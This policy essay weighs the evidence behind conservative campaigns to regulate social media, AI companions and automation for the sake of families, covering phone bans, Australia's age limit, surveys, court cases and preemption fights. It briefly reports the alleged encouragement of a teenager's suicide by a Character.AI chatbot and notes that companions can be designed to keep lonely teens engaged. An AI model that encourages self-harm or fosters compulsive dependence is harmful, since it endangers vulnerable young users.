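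Haidt's historical claim is much less secure. Haidt and Rausch point out that 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. But the report's editors, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, note in *Executive summary* (2026) that outside North America and Western Europe young people's happiness has not declined relative to adults', though social media is just as common there. Other parts of a child's life may also matter more than social media. In findings from the report reproduced in Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was six times as large as that associated with moving from high to low social media use. That comparison is also a correlation, and being happy may make children feel that they belong.

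Expert bodies have not settled the matter either, and politicians can find authoritative reviews on both sides. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

### Phone bans and Australia's age limit

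School phone bans are the most popular of Haidt's norms, and their results so far are mixed. In 2025 Victoria Goodyear and colleagues at the University of Birmingham compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools. Pupils at schools that restricted phones had no better mental well-being than the others and spent about as much time on their phones over the week. The researchers compared schools at a single point in time, so they could not rule out that schools with worse problems had been quicker to restrict phones. David Figlio and Umut Özek followed pupils in a large Florida district before and after a ban. Suspensions rose in the first year, and test scores improved slightly in the second. Bans may well be worthwhile for their effect on lessons, but the benefit Haidt's thesis predicts is better mental health.

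Australia went further in December 2025, when it began requiring the major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Researchers at the University of Newcastle questioned 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months later. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but often they only had to state their age or supply a photo. Some 15% to 19% used a fake account.

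Daily use held steady among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. This difference may reflect a small effect of the law, but the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. A second, somewhat more encouraging study found that the share of children with accounts had fallen from 52% to 42%, although about eight in ten still used the platforms, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of chatbots, which they might have turned to instead.

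Odgers predicted that age limits would not work well in practice, and the results from the first three months support her prediction. These results don't show that social media is harmless, because the limits barely changed what children do and so can't show what would happen if they stopped using it. Stricter enforcement would test Haidt's thesis much better.

### AI companions and "infinite patience"

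Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family (with Michael Toscano)*, a May 2026 podcast interview, covered why "infinite patience" can harm children's growth, according to its episode page. The idea is that people mature through friction. Children learn to wait, apologise and compromise because their friends get bored, take offence and want a turn, whereas a chatbot that never tires of them doesn't require them to do any of this.

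Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on children's media, made the same argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), saying that companions offer teenagers "a frictionless alternative to the messiness of human relationships". *AI Chatbots*, a guide for parents from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP), says that children have to learn to handle disagreement and tension, and warns that companions can keep them from doing so at the right age.

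The argument that a chatbot's patience harms children depends on the chatbot taking the place of other people. Psychiatric Times (2026) suggests that a companion may instead help someone with social anxiety or autism engage with others, by giving them a safe place to practise conversation. Most children seem less invested in companions than either account implies. Michael Robb, also of Common Sense Media, told Children and Screens that the majority use them for entertainment and out of curiosity.

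In the largest survey so far, Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The news site 404 Media reported in November 2026 that 33% had used AI as a companion and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% or so had all used AI companions, nearly four in five companion users would still have had such a friendship. Most users have therefore not replaced all their friends with AI, although they may see or confide in them less.

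The link between AI companion use and loneliness fits Toscano's view that companions isolate people, but it would also appear if lonely people sought out companions, or if something else, such as depression, led to both. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It can show who uses companions as friends, and if those users are lonely, a product built to keep them talking deserves attention whether or not it caused their loneliness.

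Two experiments with adults had mixed results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person in the short term. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Those who chose to use the chatbot most ended up lonelier and socialised less, but the researchers did not control how much each person used it, so that finding has the same weakness as Gallup's. A companion might well relieve loneliness for an evening but isolate someone over a year. No one has yet run the long trial with children needed to test Toscano's argument.

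Campaigners most often cite the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. Toscano and Hayden write that the chatbot encouraged him to take his own life, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, says that it "convinced" him. Both present the lawsuit's allegations as fact. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. The case is a strong reason to examine how these products respond to a child in crisis, but it cannot show how common such harm is.

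With so little direct evidence, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Haidt now regards AI as the largest disrupter of childhood yet, according to Brookings' *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026). *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, published in his newsletter After Babel, argues that society should assume technologies that radically alter childhood are harmful until someone shows them to be safe. That is a reasonable rule for a parent choosing a toy, but adopting it is a decision about risk and does not add to the evidence that companions do harm.

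### AI romance

Toscano's best-known figure on romance comes from a survey of 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 39 that YouGov ran for IFS in mid-2024. Wang and Toscano (2024) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* that 25% thought AI girlfriends and boyfriends could replace real-life romance. The question asked respondents to predict how likely this was in society, on a four-point scale with no option for people who had no view. When asked about themselves, only 7% of those neither married nor living with a partner were open to an AI partner, including the fewer than 1% who already had one, while 71% were against the idea or uncomfortable with it.

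Toscano and Hayden nevertheless told the White House that the 25% held a "despairing view" that could have a devastating effect on marriage rates. The survey does not connect the answer to anyone's plans to marry, and a happily married respondent could have given it based on the news.

Toscano and Hayden also misreported a finding about family background. In March 2025 they cited an Institute for Family Studies (IFS) analysis as evidence that people whose parents had not stayed together were "much more likely" to welcome an AI friend or partner. That analysis, *Young Adults From Intact Families Are Less Comfortable With AI Relationships*, published in February 2025, found no meaningful link between openness and family background. IFS had expected young adults whose parents were married when they were 16 to be the least open to AI relationships, but the researchers said plainly that this hypothesis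 had failed. Those from intact families were more often opposed to AI friendships, by 61% to 52%, and to AI romance, by 75% to 66%. But openness was very low in both groups, and the others were mostly just less sure.

A later survey, by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and IFS, is more useful because it covered behaviour. Its respondents were 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. According to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*, 15% regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, and half of them wished their real partner behaved more like the chatbot. Users' relationships were less stable. Toscano called the practice "a recipe for confusion and frustration", but Willoughby, the lead author, left open whether the chatbots weaken relationships or people in weak relationships turn to chatbots.

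The same uncertainty affects an earlier Institute for Family Studies (IFS) finding that people open to AI lovers were three times as likely to be completely dissatisfied with life. Toscano and his colleague Grant Bailey favor the second reading. In IFS's *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them*, they predict that AI lovers will sell best where human relationships are already weak. If they are right, AI companions are at first a symptom of the decline in marriage but could later worsen it.

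### Marriage, births and men's jobs

Independent research on the internet and family formation has mixed findings. Andriana Bellou found in 2015 that the spread of broadband had raised marriage rates among Americans in their twenties, presumably because it helped them meet. Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst credited broadband with at least 7% of the fall in American teenage births between 1999 and 2007, a change that most family advocates welcome. In Germany, Francesco Billari and colleagues found that broadband raised births among highly educated women, partly by letting them work from home. These studies do not refute Toscano, because they deal mainly with home broadband before smartphones were widespread. But they do show that "technology" is too broad a cause, since broadband alone raised births in one group and lowered them in another.

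Toscano's claim about jobs has more research behind it. He and Hayden warn that automation could damage marriage by eliminating work such as trucking. They rely on *Good Jobs, Strong Families*, in which Martsolf and Wilcox (2025) used census survey data on 61,284 working men aged 25 to 54 without college degrees. Martsolf and Wilcox counted a job as good if it paid over $60,000 a year, was full-time and stable, and came with health insurance.

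| Industry | Married with children at home | Job with all three good features |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 70% | 33% |
| Public order and safety | 54% | 54% |
| Trucking | 44% | 25% |
| Construction | 42% | 21% |
| Manufacturing | 40% | 29% |
| Healthcare | 35% | 23% |
| Retail | 34% | 19% |
| Food and hospitality | 29% | 12% |

Truckers are more likely to be family men than men who work in shops, restaurants or hospitals. But job quality explains only 23% of the gap between truckers and food workers, and healthcare jobs score almost as well as trucking jobs on quality even though the marriage rate is nine points lower. The insurance measure also overstates how much job quality explains, because it counts cover that a man gets through his wife. Martsolf and Wilcox say that they have not proved causation, that reliable men may be better at getting both good jobs and wives, and that men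 look for better work once they have a family to support. Toscano and Hayden nevertheless write that trucking "fosters" marriage, which implies causation.

Better evidence comes from towns that lost their factories. The World Economic Forum's *This is the impact of economic decline on marriage and fertility rates* (2017) describes research by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson on American areas hit hard by foreign competition. Marriage declined where the losses fell mainly on men's jobs. Selection is much less of a problem here, because imports hit these towns because of what their factories made, not because local men were poor marriage prospects. If automation removed trucking jobs as abruptly, it would be reasonable to expect fewer marriages.

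Lost wages do not necessarily explain the national decline in marriage. Sheffield (2026), a Heritage Foundation researcher, points out that men's median earnings have been fairly stable or rising over the past 30 years, while marriage has fallen sharply among working-class Americans. Martsolf and Wilcox cite an 11% fall in real wages for less-educated workers, but their figure covers 1979 to 2019. Both accounts can be right, because a sudden loss of men's jobs can do lasting damage to marriage in one town even if most of the national decline has other causes.

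## Whether conservatives should regulate technology or leave it to markets and parents

Free-market conservatives expect Toscano's kind of regulation to do more harm than good. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues for light-touch rules that meet core concerns without sacrificing innovation in AI. One argument for leaving phones to parents is that they can refuse to buy one, choose one without a browser or turn on its parental controls. They can also treat a steady 13-year-old differently from an impulsive one, while a statute has to set one age for everybody. Free-market conservatives also dislike having fifty different sets of state rules, because start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford the lawyers needed to comply with them all.

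Civil-liberties groups worry more about adults. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a child-safety bill that would require platforms to protect users they know are minors. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects that most platforms could not simply trust the ages users give and would turn to driving licences, passports and facial scans. His colleague McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, calls the bill an attempt to control Americans' browsing and private messages. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Roll Call that government may pursue people who use a website to do harm but may not "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech".

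Accelerationists oppose regulation because they fear it will hold back American companies and let China overtake them. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, quote David Sacks, the investor Trump appointed as his AI adviser, as saying that America must "do everything we can to help our companies win", which means removing red tape. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further and calls developing AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children".

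### How Toscano and his allies reply

Responding in Compact to concerns about China, Toscano argues that AI is so unappealing that its promoters have to sell it as a national-security necessity. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether regulation would slow American firms down. IFS gives a better answer elsewhere, arguing that government can protect industry and families at the same time. This is easy to believe for companion chatbots, since preventing them from flirting with 14-year-olds would not hold back weapons development or scientific discovery. It is harder to believe for trucking, where delaying automation would sacrifice some of the productivity that accelerationists want.

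His reply on parental choice is stronger. Toscano and Hayden call it "morally unconscionable" that parents have had to protect children from technologies their own government helped create. A common rule lets families do what many of them already want. A parent acting alone has to contend with both a company that designs its product for compulsive use and the fact that other children use it. A girl without a phone misses the group chat, so each family gives in partly because the others have. The students who would have paid to leave TikTok if most of their campus left too were in the same position.

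Families can also act together without a legislature, through a school policy or a pledge among the parents of one class. Law has a clear advantage when the group is too large for that, as with a social network. The argument from peer pressure is much weaker for AI companions, because children use them alone and a child without one misses little if classmates have them. The case for regulating them has to rest on their design and on evidence of harm, which is still limited.

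Companies have some reason to complain about a patchwork of state laws, since legislators in 27 states introduced hundreds of online child-safety bills in the first half of 2026 alone. Toscano's allies say that the states acted because Congress would not. Joel Thayer, whom Toscano counts as a friend of the cause, accepts in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026) that Congress should override state law to some extent. But he calls preemption "a bargain", in which Congress owes stronger federal protections the more it takes from the states. Companies would then get a single set of rules, provided those rules were demanding.

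Toscano answers the civil-liberties groups mostly on legal grounds, pointing to the Supreme Court's approval of age checks on pornography sites. This does not address the practical worry that a company holding scans of millions of passports may lose them. A law could reduce that risk by having a separate service check the document and pass on only a yes or no.

### What Toscano wants government to do

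Toscano and Hayden sent the White House five recommendations in March 2025, when it was asking for advice on its AI plan:

1. Create a President's Council on Technology and the Family to advise the executive branch.
2. Require federal agencies to assess how AI affects families.
3. Put people with expertise on the family on the committees that steer federal AI research.
4. Help workers who lose jobs or hours to automation, through retraining, regional grants and a programme modelled on the aid that once went to workers hurt by foreign trade.
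5. Protect minors from AI-generated abuse images, from chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners, and from other harms.

The first three would not stop a company from selling any product. The fifth comes with a much larger demand, that AI sexual or romantic companions "should not be permitted to come to market in the United States". This ban would apply to adults as well as children. The free-market objection is strongest here, because adults can choose for themselves and nobody has shown that these products keep them from marrying.

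In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, Toscano and Burchfiel also support a right for families to sue an AI company whose product contributed to a child's suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis or addiction, and a "duty of loyalty", which would oblige companies to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must for patients and clients. The duty would govern how products are designed, whereas a lawsuit comes after the harm and requires the family to prove what caused it. A company could not, for example, tune a chatbot to keep a lonely teenager talking at two in the morning. The duty would be hard to apply when a user disagrees about what is in their best interests.

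By November 2025, Toscano wanted the affected groups to have a role inside the government. In Compact, he proposed an interagency working group on technology and the family and backed a council to connect the White House's science and faith offices. He also wanted a summit with unions and a committee of truckers, managers and union leaders to plan for automated trucks. In March he had asked mainly for help for workers after they lost their jobs, but he now wrote that they needed more, including contracts to keep trucking "a primarily human craft".

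Cochrane proposes collective bargaining over data, which would rely less on officials. He thinks individual data rights and top-down privacy rules both often fail, so he would let households, churches and small businesses form "Data Rights Associations" to negotiate for them. Companies would have to bargain in good faith, a neutral arbitrator would settle deadlocks, and each association would owe its members duties of care and loyalty. Conservatives who distrust both Washington and Silicon Valley may like the idea. But a regulator would still have to certify the associations, and companies that complain about following fifty sets of state rules could have to follow many more negotiated ones.

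### Assessing an AI tutor

Toscano and Hayden take the questions for their family assessments from a 1999 federal law. Applied to an AI tutor for schoolchildren, they might produce something like this:

| What the assessment asks about | In the tutor's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and safety of the family | Fewer arguments over homework | The child confides in it instead of a parent |
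| Parents' authority over education | Parents can read the sessions and set limits | The school requires it and parents cannot refuse |
| Family functions | It shows a parent how to explain fractions | It takes over from a parent who used to help |
| Family income | It costs less than a human tutor | Families have to buy a subscription to keep up |
| Whether the benefits justify the cost | Pupils later do better without it | Marks rise only while pupils are using it |
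| Young people's responsibility | It asks for the pupil's own attempt first | It writes the essay |

Nearly every answer depends on how the company designs the tutor and how the school uses it, so the questions would be useful to someone building one. They are less useful for deciding whether to allow it, because Toscano and Hayden don't say how to weigh the answers or what would count as failing. An agency could therefore reach whichever verdict it preferred. Toscano and Hayden also aim the questions at research projects that the federal government subsidises, so the questions might not apply to a tutor built entirely with private money.

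The two largest American school districts have already limited technology in schools. According to Hayden and colleagues, New York City banned AI up to eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, limited daily screen time in those grades and blocked companion chatbots in every grade. Two days later, Los Angeles barred AI in all grades. Both cities are Democratic, and both acted after pressure from parents. These limits are regulation, but they come from the local bodies that conservatives usually trust most with schools.

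### State laws and the courts

Toscano's coalition has succeeded mostly in the states, where legislators have passed dozens of laws, some drawing on IFS's models, and attorneys general have defended them in court.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages. In a passage Toscano quoted to Bullivant, Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states' power to keep children from material that is obscene for them includes the power to require proof of age. Adults have to prove their age too, but Thomas treated that burden as incidental, so Texas did not have to meet the strictest constitutional test.

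The ruling gives much less support to laws on social media and app stores. Minors have no right to obscene material, but they do have a right to read the news, argue about politics and message their friends, all of which they can do on social networks. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That December a federal judge blocked a Texas law on app stores, comparing it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. Neither order was a final ruling, but both show that the pornography ruling did not settle whether these other laws are constitutional.

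### The fight over preemption

The coalition's biggest victory in Congress came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Toscano gives most of the credit to others. Senator Marsha Blackburn offered the amendment, and she and Hawley had opposed the moratorium publicly. IFS signed letters, published editorials and ran a poll. Toscano told Bullivant that the two senators "stayed true", which leaves out that Blackburn had agreed to a five-year version days before the vote and then changed her mind, so the result was less certain than the final count suggests.

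Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were seeking votes for preemption again by November. When that attempt failed too, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The White House has also applied pressure directly, telling Republican legislators in Utah early in 2026 that a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans was "unfixable", according to the Institute for Family Studies.

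By June the administration was negotiating a trade in which Congress would block state AI laws and also pass federal age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. The trade resembles Thayer's bargain and is difficult for Toscano's side. He wants a federal age-verification law for pornography sites, but accepting the trade could mean losing state laws on chatbots and on work.

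Congress has not completed any such deal. The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. The bill would require platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and to offer parental controls for messaging, games and AI chatbots. States could pass stricter laws. Toscano and Hayden had welcomed an earlier House package, writing in the Daily Signal that "the dam is finally breaking". But Blackburn and two leading Democratic senators oppose the House bill as too weak and prefer KOSA, which would give platforms a "duty of care" to prevent harms including depression and eating disorders. The Senate has not voted on the KIDS Act, which will lapse in January unless the Senate acts first.

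The AI bills are also unfinished. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September Senate negotiators were drafting one that would put a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled within about two weeks.

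The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In June the two had proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave state protections for minors alone, so it threatens much less of what Toscano cares about than the 2025 moratorium did. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand in those three areas too.

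Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), so a broad moratorium is unlikely to pass. But Trump can still veto stricter rules, and Londono expects this to keep any new law modest.

### What the polls can and cannot show

IFS has polled Americans about AI eight times and, according to Hayden and colleagues, has not found voters opposed to giving lawmakers more latitude to regulate it. These results reflect both public opinion and the questions IFS asked.

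The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that 55% of 763 voters opposed blocking states from regulating AI for ten years, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. The question, asked in June 2025, was short and fair, and included neither side's arguments. A second poll that November, about adding preemption to a military spending bill, found 57% against and 19% in favour. But the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* also shows that only 43% of Trump voters were opposed, with 32% unsure. Toscano's claim that the policy defies Trump's own base is right about the direction of opinion but overstates its strength.

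The September 2025 poll of 2,000 adults is much weaker evidence. Respondents had to pick which should be the higher priority for Congress, preventing state laws "that could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or passing guardrails against "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide" among children. Ninety per cent chose the guardrails. Few people would choose otherwise, and Congress could do both. The question also did not mention China or jobs, the usual arguments for the industry. Toscano later wrote in Compact that 96% of Trump voters had put safeguards first. The correct figure is 89%, and the 96% comes from a separate question about chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors.

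Toscano and Stone took more care with the January 2026 survey of almost 6,200 voters. They included an experiment in which each respondent considered one congressional candidate, whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. Respondents then said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support from both parties' voters. Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support in the 17 most pro-Trump states, but not in the others.

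Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the candidate's position. It does not show that anyone would actually switch, and Toscano and Stone advise treating such answers with caution. They also divided the country into red, purple and blue states only after noticing that Republicans in their chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere, so that pattern needs a second survey to confirm it.

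Their figures don't fully support their conclusion that Americans are sceptical of accelerationism. Sacks's statement about red tape won the agreement of 35% of voters, while 21% disagreed, and voters split almost evenly on Andreessen's statement. Far more, 60%, agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV about moral discernment, but voters can want the people who build technology to be careful and still want fewer permits.

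Question wording matters even more for schools. IFS's July 2026 YouGov survey of 2,000 parents found that 75% favoured a policy "to pause the introduction of AI into schools". IFS published the result as a preview of a report planned for November. Also in July, the National School Choice Awareness Foundation's *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It's Used Matters* (2026) drew nearly the opposite headline from the responses of 2,053 parents. Morning Consult surveys in the spring had found that 60% of school parents favoured AI in classrooms, according to Beecher Local's *Survey* (2026). In November, Terry's *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (2026) reported that 56% of parents wanted schools to block pupils' use of AI completely.

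Opinion may have changed over those months, but probably not that much. Many parents seem to want AI kept away from their children until someone shows that it helps, and also want schools to prepare their children for it. *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), which reports polling by the National Parents Union, another advocacy group, found that 85% of parents wanted schools to teach AI safety. A school board could therefore cite one of these polls to support almost any policy.

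Independent polls support Toscano's broader claim that the public wants AI regulated. In a Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with America's technological rivalry with China, so the result is hard to attribute to a sponsor hostile to the industry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought government had done too little to regulate AI.

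Support for leaving the job to the states is weaker. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reported that 54% of voters thought the industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, compared with 51% for the federal government and only 39% for state governments. IFS has shown that voters dislike blocking state laws when the question offers no replacement, but it has not shown that they would reject a strict federal law that replaced those laws.
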